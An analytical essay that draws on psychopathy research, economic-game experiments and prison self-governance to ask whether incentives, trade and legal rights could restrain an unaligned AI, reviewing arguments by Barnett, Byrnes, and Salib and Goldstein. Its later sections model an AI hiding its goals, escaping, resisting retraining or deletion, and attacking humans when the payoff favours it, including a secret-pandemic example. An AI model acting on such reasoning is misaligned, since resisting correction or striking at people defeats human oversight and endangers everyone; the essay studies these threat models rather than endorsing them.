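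In ordinary life, a single meeting may lead to a lasting relationship, so a new partner's value depends partly on possible future dealings. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais and colleagues (2013) asked whether people with psychopathic traits treat partners differently according to that value. This is the question closest to the argument about AI. They suggest that clinical psychopathy may mean defecting on everyone, while milder traits lead people to defect selectively.

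*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports an experiment with 105 American students, who came in groups of three strangers of the same sex, supposedly for a study of small talk. After ten minutes of conversation, each student unexpectedly had to play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two. A student could keep $3 or give it to the other, in which case the experimenters doubled it. If both gave, each ended up with $6, and if both kept, each ended up with $3. If only one gave, that student got nothing and the other got $9.

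Students chose to cooperate 66 percent of the time. Primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy, had no clear overall effect on cooperation. But high scorers were less likely to cooperate with someone who had interrupted them often in conversation, or with someone with whom they had found no shared acquaintance, field of study or other common ground. The researchers took both as signs that a person would be of little value as a future companion.

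The result fits the argument well, but a perfectly calculating player would have defected even on promising partners. To keep each student's choices secret, the experimenters gave one person in every group a random payoff instead of the real one, so a partner who received nothing could not be sure who was to blame. A player could therefore have defected and still kept a partner's goodwill. The high scorers may have followed a habit that usually serves people well, or may have liked some partners more than others. An AI might lack both the habit and the liking. The finding also depends on how psychopathy combined with two features of a short chat, and such patterns can easily arise by chance among 105 people.

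The students in the same experiment could not tell who would defect on them, and people who watched the conversations on video did little better. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) reports that other players were no more likely to expect defection from high scorers, or to defect on them. If ten minutes of conversation does not reveal a selfish partner, people have to rely on his record or the penalties he faces.

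### Offers the other side can refuse

Researchers can measure the effect of a threat of punishment by comparing two bargaining games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. People commonly offer about 20 percent of the money in the dictator game and 40 percent in the ultimatum game. If psychopathic people respond to the threat of punishment, they should be unusually stingy in the dictator game and close to normal in the ultimatum game.

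In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, Osumi and Ohira (2017) asked 348 Japanese students to imagine dividing 1,000 yen in both games, once with a stranger and once with a friend. The table gives the average offer and how much it changed with each additional point of primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale.

| Imagined partner | Average offer (yen) | Change per point of primary psychopathy (yen) |
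|---|---|---|
| Stranger who must accept | 372 | −9.1 |
| Stranger who can refuse | 493 | −3.1 |
| Friend who must accept | 462 | −2.1 (not significant) |
| Friend who can refuse | 500 | −0.9 (not significant) |

A student who scored six points above average, or about one standard deviation, would offer about 54 yen less than the average student to a stranger who could not refuse. If the stranger could refuse, the difference would shrink by two thirds, to 18 yen. High scorers raised their offers to strangers by about 158 yen when refusal became possible, and low scorers by about 87 yen.

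Osumi and Ohira see the remaining gap as a sign that people high in primary psychopathy have a weaker sense of fairness in general. The gap could equally reflect good bargaining. An offer of 475 yen out of 1,000 is nearly an even split, and few people would give up 475 yen to protest against it, so a selfish player can keep a little extra with little risk of a refusal.

Psychopathy was only weakly linked to what students offered a friend, even when the friend could not refuse, perhaps because the students expected to go on seeing their friends. This agrees with the results of Gervais and colleagues, though no money changed hands in this study. Each student also answered all four questions in a row and could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

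Evidence from offenders points in the same direction but is very limited. Osumi and Ohira recount that Koenigs and colleagues (2010) found that six offenders high in primary psychopathy offered less than other offenders in the dictator game and about the same in the ultimatum game. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* reports that they also refused unfair offers more often than others did. A player who wanted only money would have no reason to refuse it from someone they would never meet again. These refusals, like the retaliation among Canadian students, suggest that anger or a wish for revenge can motivate psychopathic people, so they are an imperfect model of an AI that calculates coldly.

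Two other studies fit less well. The experiment on intergroup bias tested 60 British students, 50 of them women, and found that primary psychopathy had no effect on offers in either game. Few of these students scored high, so any effect would have been hard to detect. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* reports that people higher in primary psychopathy made more unfair choices whether or not the partner could take revenge, and that their bodies reacted less while they made those choices. If a weak bodily response to danger makes people discount a threat they know about, sanctions would work less well on people high in psychopathy than on other selfish agents. An AI would not share that weakness, though it might underestimate threats for other reasons.

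### What the pooled results support

These experiments are small, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better guide. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in economic games. Across 31 samples with 5,381 people, psychopathy had a correlation of −0.16 (95 percent confidence interval −0.22 to −0.10) with prosocial behaviour, meaning choices that benefit others, such as cooperating or making a generous offer.

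This effect is real but small. If half the people in a group scored high in psychopathy and half the group cooperated, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that about 42 percent of the high scorers cooperated, compared with about 58 percent of the low scorers. Thielmann and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.35 and 0.02, so we should expect some experiments to find a marked difference and others to find none.

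The correlations for separate games bear more directly on the argument:

| Game and role | What the other player can do | Correlation with psychopathy | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, dividing the money | Nothing | −0.19 | 15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and similar games | Defect as well | −0.13 | 17 |
| Trust game, deciding what to return | Nothing further | −0.12 | 3 |
| Ultimatum game, making the offer | Refuse | −0.05 | 8 |

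The link is strongest in games where the other player is helpless, and too weak to distinguish from zero where the other player can refuse. We would expect this pattern if the prospect of sanctions made people cooperate when conscience didn't. But the differences between the games were not statistically significant overall, so they may be partly due to chance.

Thielmann and colleagues also found that psychopathy was less strongly linked to selfish choices when players could gain or lose real rewards than when their decisions were hypothetical. Osumi and Ohira's study used imaginary yen, so it may have exaggerated how stingy high scorers are.

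A selfish player has more reason to cooperate in repeated games than in single ones, so the effect of psychopathy should be smaller in them. Thielmann and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two in their main analysis, which had nine samples for single games and six for repeated ones. When they also accounted for how sharply the players' interests conflicted, psychopathy was more strongly associated with selfish choices in repeated games. Six samples are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that the prospect of further rounds narrows the gap between high scorers and other players. One possible reason is that repetition also gives quarrels time to escalate, and people who readily retaliate may get stuck in mutual defection.

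A separate set of meta-analyses by Gunschera, Brazil and Driessen, *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, also found that people with higher levels of psychopathy tend to cooperate less. But it found no difference in how far people took account of another player's power to retaliate. This is probably the most helpful result for the argument, because it concerns how people respond to sanctions and not just how much they cooperate on average. How much people high in psychopathy earned compared with others depended on the game.

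There is fair evidence that students who score high on psychopathy questionnaires are somewhat more selfish than others and that they restrain themselves when a partner can refuse an offer. The evidence that they treat valuable partners better is weaker. Much less is known about people with clinical psychopathy. In the collection of Thielmann and colleagues, about 96 percent of the results for all personality traits came from self-report questionnaires, and the two experiments described here with psychopathic patients and offenders involved 24 people and six people. These participants exploited a lenient opponent and made normal offers when refusal was possible. Both results suggest that they respond to incentives, but only the offers show incentives making them behave better.

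Good behaviour in the laboratory may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside it. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders*, a review of 16 studies, starts from the puzzle that highly psychopathic people often manipulate or harm others in real life but make much the same judgments as other people in experiments. A game lasts a few minutes, its rules are plain and its stakes are small, so even an impulsive person can keep track of what pays. Players also know that researchers will see what they choose. Balafoutas and colleagues admit that highly psychopathic inmates may have adapted their choices in the hope of making a better impression on the researchers and the prison authorities.

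## What keeps psychopathic people in check outside the laboratory?

A psychopathic person who cheats can lose a job, a marriage or years of freedom, and the argument assumes that many psychopathic people cooperate to avoid such losses. *The Criminal Psychopath* (Kiehl and Hoffman, 2011) estimates that about 93 percent of psychopathic men in the United States were in prison or jail, on probation or on parole, which makes it doubtful that many of them cooperate for this reason.

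### How many are in prison?

Kiehl, a neuroscientist, and Hoffman, a judge, started from the common assumption that 1 percent of men are psychopathic, which came to about 1.15 million adult American men. About 6.72 million men were in prison or jail, on probation or on parole. Kiehl and Hoffman estimated that 16 percent of these men, or 1.075 million, were psychopathic. By these figures, 93 percent of psychopathic men in the United States were in one of those groups.

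The 16 percent figure applies to prisoners, but most of the 6.72 million men were on probation or parole, often for lesser offences. Only about two million were incarcerated. If 16 percent of those were psychopathic, that is 320,000 men, or 28 percent of all psychopathic men. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that 1 percent of men are psychopathic. If the true share were 0.8 percent, the country would have 920,000 psychopathic men, fewer than the number supposedly under supervision.

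Kiehl and Hoffman also write that psychopaths are 20 to 25 times more likely than other people to be in prison. Even so, most psychopaths could be free. If 28 percent of psychopathic men were in prison, compared with about 1.5 percent of other men, they would be 19 times as likely to be there, but 72 percent would be free. Some of those free men would have served a sentence earlier, so the share who ever go to prison must be higher than 28 percent.

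How many people count as psychopathic depends on the measure. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics.

| Studies included | Share counted as psychopathic |
|---|---|
| All studies | 4.5% |
| Studies using the Psychopathy Checklist or a version of it | 1.2% |
| Studies using other instruments | 5.4% |
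| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% |

The high figure for organisations comes from only three studies, with a total of 668 people. In one, researchers gave a questionnaire to 261 purchasing professionals in Australia and counted as psychopathic everyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, which was 21 percent. But as Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, about 6.7 percent of the population will always score above such a threshold if scores follow a bell curve. The method would therefore count some people as psychopathic even in a population with no psychopaths.

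The Spanish researchers instead required people to be well away from the average on most of the relevant traits. They applied six such definitions to 682 adults. Depending on the definition, 0 to 1 percent had clinical psychopathy, and 0.3 to 4.2 percent had a milder, subclinical form.

With a loose definition, the 93 percent shrinks dramatically. In the studies that reported on men separately, 7.9 percent of men counted as psychopathic. That would make about 9 million American men, and the 1.075 million whom Kiehl and Hoffman placed under supervision would be just 12 percent of them. (The real share would be higher, because many offenders who fall short of the checklist's threshold would pass a looser one.)

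A strict definition of psychopathy, such as a score of 30 out of 40 on the checklist, partly guarantees that psychopaths will have criminal records. Three of the checklist's 20 items are juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal career. Someone who has never broken the law would normally get no points for these, so they could score at most 34 and would need nearly full marks on everything else to reach 30. The checklist therefore misses most callous people who keep out of trouble, while the looser questionnaires group them with many people who are only a little colder than average. Many people with raised psychopathic traits live within the law, but it is doubtful that many of those who reach the clinical threshold do.

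### Fund managers, senators and negotiators

Some psychologists speak of "successful" psychopaths, who get ahead through traits such as fearlessness and charm. *Psychopathy to Altruism* describes them as a mixed group, from ruthless con artists to leading statesmen. The psychologist Kevin Dutton gave the Levenson questionnaire to 5,400 people online and asked about their jobs. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, chief executives, lawyers, broadcasters and salespeople had the highest scores in Britain, while care assistants, nurses and therapists had the lowest. A volunteer survey like this can at best show that such people reach good positions, not whether they got there by dealing honestly or by cheating well.

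Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner studied 101 hedge fund managers to see whether these traits are profitable. *What can a bonobo teach a hedge fund manager?*, from the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership, reports that they watched video interviews for signs such as missing emotional expressions or delight in other people's misfortunes. They then compared how the managers' main funds performed between 2005 and 2015. HedgeNordic (2017) reports that the funds returned 7.27 percent a year on average, but the 16 percent of managers with the strongest psychopathic tendencies lagged by 0.88 percent a year. According to the British Psychological Society, their investors gained about 15 percent less over ten years.

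Facial expressions in an interview are a rough substitute for a clinical assessment. A fund's returns also differ from its manager's own income, so a manager who served his clients badly might still have earned a lot. All 101 managers were successful by ordinary standards, and half of them managed more than $4.64 billion.

Other work by ten Brinke suggests that ruthless people do worst when they need somebody's willing help. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she found that US senators who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to gain co-sponsors for their bills. In *Psychopathic Personality Traits Predict Competitive Wins and Cooperative Losses in Negotiation* (2015), she and her colleagues found that people with more of these traits did better when two sides were fighting over a fixed sum, but worse when both could gain by working together.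 The argument about trade implies that selfish people who treat partners badly will lose out, notice this, and adjust. The people in these studies apparently did not adjust enough.

All such studies count fund managers who steal undetected as honest, and those who go to prison drop out of the sample. Bernard Madoff paid his earlier investors with money from later ones and reported steady profits for years before he confessed in December 2008. Whether or not he was psychopathic, he would have looked like one of the most reliable managers in any study done in 2005.

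### Callousness without impulsiveness

Impulsiveness gets many psychopathic people into prison, and callousness seems to matter less. Kennealy and colleagues (2010) pooled 32 results on 10,555 people and found that the psychopathy checklist's items on impulsive and antisocial conduct predicted violence nearly four times as strongly as its items on callousness and manipulation. Impulsive people are bad at keeping bargains that take a long time to benefit them, but also at planning thefts that nobody will trace to them.

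Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes an acquaintance whom he regards as a high-functioning sociopath. By Byrnes's account, the man began as a laboratory technician, became a professor by taking too much of the credit for a large project, and rose to head research at a major university. He recruited students with precarious visas because they could not risk quitting, however hard he pushed them. In repeated-game terms, he chose partners with no outside option. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths usually start life with handicaps, including impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and boredom with detail, and that those who end up in prison mostly lacked skill. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the type of person conviction records would miss.

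The example of the merchants who trade by post suggests what would happen if psychopathic people were not impulsive. A merchant gains 2.5 points by cheating but loses 1.5 points in every later period if he is exposed. Imagine 100 merchants without a conscience whose chances of exposure are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If they are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses are equivalent to losing only 1.5 points today. That is less than the gain from cheating, so all 100 cheat, and about 50 get caught. If they are patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are equivalent to losing 13.5 points today. Only the 19 or so whose chance of exposure is below 19 percent cheat, and fewer than two of them get caught.

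In this example, patience cuts cheating by about four fifths, which supports the argument. It cuts the number of known cheats by much more, so anyone who relied on the records would think cheating had almost vanished. A more patient planner might also be better at hiding. If careful hiding halved every merchant's risk of exposure, 37 would cheat, and three or four of them would get caught. An AI could well have both the patience and the skill at hiding, and which mattered more would depend on how closely people could watch it.

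### Do psychopathic people really lack a conscience?

In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that the diagnosis of psychopathy does not identify the kind of person it is meant to. He argues that people who receive it are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. If he is right, these people would keep their bargains for the same mixture of reasons as everyone else, and we could not learn from their behaviour how an AI without a conscience would act.

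Much of his evidence comes from *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, a review he wrote with three colleagues. It covers 66 studies of 5,711 people rated on the Psychopathy Checklist or one of its versions. In 89 percent of the tests, people with more psychopathic traits were not measurably less empathetic than others.

Counting the tests that found no significant effect can make a weak effect look like none. The studies averaged about 87 people each. If the true correlation between psychopathy and empathy were −0.1, a test on 87 people would miss it about 85 percent of the time. The review is therefore hard to reconcile with the popular picture of psychopathic people as feeling nothing for others, but it does not rule out a modest lack of empathy.

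The psychologist Ava Green defends the concept in a reply from June 2026, *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*. She suspects that the tests of empathy are at fault. Many of them ask people to recognise emotions in faces or voices, or to respond to imaginary scenarios. Someone can recognise distress without being moved by it, and Green suggests that a psychopathic person may have some basic empathy but switch it off when it gets in the way. She also notes that the checklist helps to predict who will reoffend, though how well psychopathy predicts violence is disputed, according to *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review of 33 studies. The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025) reports another complaint, that Larsen has no alternative explanation of why a few people commit so many crimes.

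Green's suggestion is plausible, but a form of empathy that appears in every test and disappears in real life would be very hard to study. The argument about AI depends on a lack of conscience, which is possible with or without empathy. Jeannette Cooperman observes in The Common Reader that if Larsen is right, the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care. Such people would have a kind of empathy but little conscience.

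Economic games measure conscience more directly than pictures of faces do. People high in psychopathy gave less in the dictator game, where the other player has no say in the split, but the correlation was only −0.19. This suggests that most of them have a somewhat weaker conscience than other people, and that few have none. Predicting an unaligned AI's behaviour from theirs therefore requires assuming that an AI with no conscience would behave like people with a weak one.

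### Barnett and Byrnes on why people obey norms

If some people lack a conscience and incentives restrain them, those incentives come largely from other people, most of whom do have a conscience. In December 2024, Byrnes and Matthew Barnett argued online about how much this matters.

Barnett thinks people seldom work out elaborate ways to deceive or rob each other because societies have developed laws and customs that usually make such plans fail. If fraud became a reliable way to get rich, others would copy it until dishonesty was normal. His example is cheating at school with ChatGPT, which spread quickly because it worked, and he expects schools to respond with measures such as written work in class. He thinks people adopted property rights and contract law because these helped them cooperate, and only later came to feel that respecting them was right. He therefore argues that rational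 AIs with similar problems should adopt similar rules, even without human feelings.

Byrnes replies that most people have never calculated whether a theft is worth the risk, because it does not occur to them to steal. He suspects that anyone who studied crime for months, as one might study economics, would find crimes with a negligible chance of detection. He argues that an innate wish to look good to those they respect holds people back, and that they experience this wish simply as a sense of what is proper.

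Byrnes argues that if about 1 percent of people are sociopaths, the other 99 percent feel strongly about the prevailing norms and will shame or punish those who break them, even when doing so harms them. This makes it fairly easy to have a police force and courts that are mostly honest. In a society where 99 percent were sociopaths, any guard might steal, and people would constantly have to consider who had access to weapons and money, as designers of cryptocurrencies already do. Byrnes would not call the rules of such a society norms, because they would last only as long as somebody had the power to enforce them, including against the enforcers.

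A simple calculation shows why the proportion might matter so much. Suppose a theft case passes through five officials, any of whom can drop it in return for a bribe. If each official has a 99 percent chance of being honest, about 95 percent of cases get past all five. If the chance is 50 percent, only about 3 percent do. Barnett's side can answer that a government could pay its officials well and dismiss those who take bribes, so that selfish officials would stay honest to keep their jobs. Game theorists have shown that purely selfish players can maintain a system of punishment if they also punish anyone who fails to punish. But the system works only if the players can see who has failed to punish, and it collapses if enough of them agree to abandon it.

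The cheating students don't fit either man's argument well. Most of them presumably have a conscience, yet many cheated as soon as it became easy, which suggests that Byrnes relies too much on the feeling that a norm is right. But the measures Barnett expects will come from teachers and parents who care about cheating, many of whom gain little from stopping it.

### Paying to punish a stranger

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people will pay to punish others. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. A student could keep the money or put some of it into a common project. For every unit put in, each of the four members received 0.4 units, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the giver got back only 0.4. In some rounds, students could then pay to punish others, and every unit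 they spent took 3 units away from the target.

The experimenters changed the groups after each round so that no two students met twice. A purely selfish student would never have punished anyone, since only other students could benefit if the target behaved better later. Yet 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given less than average. Almost 40 percent of students gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while almost 60 percent gave nothing in the last round without it.

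Before any punishment, a student who kept all 20 units was 12 units better off than if he had given them all away. If each partner who cared about fairness spent 2 units on punishing him, he would lose 6 units per such partner. Three of them would take 18 units from him, so he would have done better to give, but with only one he would still come out 6 ahead. A free rider would nearly always have three such partners if 99 percent of people cared about fairness, and would hardly ever meet one if only 1 percent did. The selfish students who gave generously were responding to incentives, as Barnett's theory predicts, but less selfish students had created those incentives without gaining anything themselves.

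For punishment to sustain cooperation, people must also roughly agree about what deserves it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, participants often punished those who had given the most, and punishment did much less to raise contributions. Such punishment was more common in societies where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Byrnes's 99 percent must therefore share roughly the same norms as well as care about them.

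The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) doubts that punishment that also harms the punisher does much to sustain cooperation outside the laboratory. He argues that small communities rely mainly on methods that take little effort or risk, such as gossip and avoidance. This helps Barnett's argument, because avoiding a known cheat is in a selfish trader's interest. A society of selfish agents could probably keep small frauds in check this way. It would have more trouble with a cheat who robbed others but was a profitable customer, since each trader would have a reason to keep serving him. Psychopathic people also retaliate, as the high-scoring Canadian students did, but those students were responding to wrongs done to themselves.

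### Groups with many high scorers

Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, come closest to testing Byrnes's claim about proportions. They gave students at Southampton University a psychopathy questionnaire and counted the top quarter as high scorers. They put 190 students into 23 groups in which none, about a fifth or about half of the members scored high.

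The players in each group formed a ring and kept the same two neighbours for all 50 rounds. In each round, a player could do nothing or pay 20 points to give each neighbour 60. Each player earned 100 points a round if everyone paid and nothing if nobody did. An earlier experiment had found that people keep cooperating under these conditions.

The researchers' estimates imply that a typical player cooperated about 70 percent of the time in groups where no one scored high on psychopathy, 62 percent where a fifth did, and 49 percent where half did. Only the groups where half scored high differed clearly from those where no one did. A player's own score made no detectable difference after controlling for the group's make-up, so low scorers also seem to have cooperated less in mixed groups. Players who reported adjusting to their neighbours' behaviour also cooperated less, perhaps because they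 copied defection more readily than generosity.

As Byrnes would expect, a few selfish members did little measurable harm, but a large number changed how the group behaved. The evidence is weaker than 190 players would suggest, because members of a group influence one another and the main result really compares eight groups with nine. The students also had much lower psychopathy scores than people in two earlier studies, and even the "high" scorers were probably nothing like Byrnes's sociopaths. Players also couldn't punish just one neighbour. If they stopped paying, they hurt both, even if one had been generous all along. Better sanctions might have kept the mixed groups together, as Barnett would predict.

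### Order among prisoners

Prisons are closer to a society in which few people can rely on anyone's conscience. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the economist David Skarbek describes how California's prisoners govern themselves. They trade in drugs and other forbidden goods, and no court will help a dealer whose customer refuses to pay. For a long time, an unwritten convict code kept order. Prisoners knew each other, and a man who informed on others or failed to pay his debts soon got a bad reputation. As the prisons filled up with strangers, reputations no longer spread well enough to keep order, and gangs took over.

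A new prisoner usually has to join a group, often along racial lines, and the group answers for what he does. If he fails to pay for drugs, his group may settle the debt, make him work it off or beat him. So a seller only needs to know the group's reputation. Gang leaders also have a selfish reason to prevent riots, because the guards respond by locking prisoners in their cells, which stops the drug trade.

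This is the best support for Barnett among the evidence here. Violent men with little reason to trust each other built a system that enforces debts and limits fighting, largely because they benefited from it. But only about one in six male prisoners in America counts as psychopathic on the checklist. Most of the others presumably have some conscience and some loyalty to their group, and many sincerely despise informers. The state also feeds and confines the prisoners, and its guards limit what any gang can do.

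The gangs' order does not protect everyone. Informers and sex offenders, whom no group will accept, often have to ask the guards to house them separately. Who pays for that order also depends on whom the gangs have power over. Skarbek describes how the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, taxes drug dealers on the streets of Southern California. The dealers pay because they expect to end up in jail eventually, where the gang can hurt or protect them. A dealer who was certain he would never go to jail would have much less reason to pay.

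## Could contracts and property rights make trade the better choice for an AI?

California's prisoners built their own system for collecting drug debts because no court would hear their claims. An unaligned AI would have no court to turn to either, because the law treats it as its owner's property. Barnett, who debated Byrnes on why people obey norms, thinks we should seriously consider giving such AIs legal freedoms. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a human. If it stole steel or cheated its suppliers, people might confine it or switch it off, and then it would make no paperclips. If it could own property and trade, it could earn money, buy steel and run a factory in the open. Barnett expects it to make more paperclips that way.

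Barnett thinks AIs with goals of their own will probably appear before any AI can take over the world. Their makers will be able to retrain or delete them at any time, so these AIs will have good reason to hide their goals or try to escape. An AI with legal freedoms could instead say what it wanted and offer something in return. If AIs turn out to share human values, he adds, people will have lost little by granting the freedoms, because such AIs could give their earnings away.

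Barnett excludes some agents from his argument. An AI that valued theft for its own sake would keep stealing no matter how much it owned, and two agents who want exactly opposite things have nothing to trade. He thinks few possible goals are like this.

Byrnes replies that an AI can profit from harm without valuing it. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, which would not make it ill, but had a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would go ahead. The threat of losing its property would deter this AI only if the chance of getting caught were above 50 percent. Barnett answers that people still control most of the physical world and would retaliate fiercely. He also wants legal freedoms for AIs to work alongside technical controls, not replace them, so his case depends on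 effective enforcement as well as good laws.

### Why both sides attack when AIs have no rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) model a similar idea as a game between humans and AIs. The AIs have goals that partly conflict with human goals, and they can anticipate what others will do. They are moderately powerful, which means they are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to count on defeating humanity with little loss to themselves.

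Under present law, a company may copy, change or delete an AI it owns. The company will want to retrain or replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent, because one with 80 percent overlap would be worth much more to it. The AI could then no longer pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it did, the police and the government would side with the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Each side also has a reason to disable the other permanently, since a damaged opponent might recover and retaliate.

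In the game, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans attack an AI when they switch it off, retrain it or take complete control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These are the payoffs of the two merchants in the prisoner's dilemma, multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

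Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment does not help because it already expects the worst. In the steel mill example, too, an AI that may not trade gains nothing from peace, and if its owner will delete it anyway, it loses nothing more from a failed raid. Any chance of success then makes the raid worthwhile, whereas the AI that could trade needed a chance above 69 percent.

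The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If war did so much damage that even a surprise attacker got less than 3,000, neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. The two sides might then live in peace without contracts.

### How many small contracts change the best strategy

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore hope that ordinary trade will give both sides a reason to keep the peace. An AI that needs computing power, for example, might design a vaccine in exchange for time on computers that humans own. If either side broke that contract, the other could sue, because the courts would still exist.

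A single exchange of this kind is the merchants' dilemma with its original payoffs. If a court makes a cheat pay damages, both sides end up with 2 after legal costs. Each gets 3 from honest dealing, so honesty is then the best choice for both.

Salib and Goldstein next let the players choose repeatedly between attacking and trading. A surprise attack earns 5,000 but ends the game. A trade earns only 3 but leaves both sides able to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each player has earned 5,001, which is more than a surprise attack earns. The core of the hopeful case is that a selfish AI leaves people alone because it gains more by trading with them than by attacking them.

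The calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players discounted the future, they would generally just need more trades. That is true only of very patient players. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor from one trade to the next is above 0.9994. For an AI that trades every day, that means a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which seems achievable. For one that trades once a week, it is 0.97.

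Larger deals would help more than extra patience. If each trade earned 30 instead of 3, a party that trades daily would need a yearly discount factor of only 0.11.

The model also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has earned so far. In a three-round version in the appendix, each trade earns 4 and a surprise attack earns 10, so two honest traders finish with 12 each and an attacker with only 10. But a real AI would keep its earlier profits, so if it traded twice and then attacked, it would finish with 8 plus 10, or 18. So trade is the better choice only if there is no foreseeable last round, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. Salib makes the same point in a podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. If both sides could see that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war at that point, and each would have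 a reason to strike first.

Even when trade has no foreseeable end, each side has to trust the other not to attack. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The more valuable trade is, the more risk of attack a side can accept and still do better by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should keep trading unless it thinks humans are more than 83 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 6,000, the limit falls to 50 percent. At 5,001, the value after 1,667 trades, the AI does better to attack even if it thinks the chance of a human attack is only one in a thousand.

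For this reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. Humans could still make these weak AIs work for nothing, so by agreeing to pay them, humans would give up free labor and show that they were serious about trade.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Hindus and Muslims clash less today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence, because people in the Indian cities may have traded more because they were already peaceful. But voting is very different from deciding whether to attack, and most people in both studies presumably had a conscience. Trade may have changed how they felt about the other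 group as well as what they stood to gain, while an AI that wants paperclips would respond only to the gain.

### Why protection from harm is not enough

Contracts would be of little use to an AI if anyone could take what it earned, so Salib and Goldstein add the right to own property. They also add the right to sue for torts, which are wrongs such as injuring a person or damaging their belongings. If people could destroy an AI without consequences, they could force it to accept any terms.

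Their historical example is the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreigners could not recover loans they had made to merchants the Inquisition later imprisoned, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese at all. Corporations already have all three rights, although they are not human and exist to pursue their own goals.

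People who worry that AIs might suffer usually propose a different kind of right, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has only such protections and whose owner can still make it work all day. In their model, humans who exploit a protected AI get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to war, which would bring it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3,000. So the AI obeys and there is peace.

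This peace is fragile, however. The two sides are dividing 5,000, and the AI must get more than 1,000 while humans keep more than 3,000. If a lone attacker could win only 3,999, that would be the total to divide, and no division would satisfy both. Humans would also be less safe if they were kinder to the AI and left it alone instead of exploiting it, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

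An AI would also have reason to doubt that the protections would last. Every improvement in its treatment requires its owner to give something up, so the owner is always tempted to reverse it. Contracts are more credible because both sides gain from them, and an owner who cancels them loses what the AI supplies in return, such as vaccines.

Once an AI has property, a court can take some of it away. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as reporting how it uses computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would set penalties by how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation might do no harm at first. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private.

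Sekatskaya would go further and give an AI permanent ownership of the computers it runs on and of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. An attack would then be less tempting, since the AI would no longer have to fight for its survival. But the AI would also be harder to punish, because confiscating its computers or retraining it would violate its rights.

It is not obvious who would sign such contracts. *How to Count AIs* imagines two copies of the AI model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They have the same weights but might be rivals. The paper proposes giving legal identity to a kind of company, an "A-corp", which AIs would run and people could sue. The AI in control would give wide powers only to AIs it trusted to share its goals. It could still hire an AI with quite different goals for a narrow task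 and let it use a small share of the company's resources in return. Similarly, a firm can employ a psychopathic bookkeeper if someone else has to sign the cheques.

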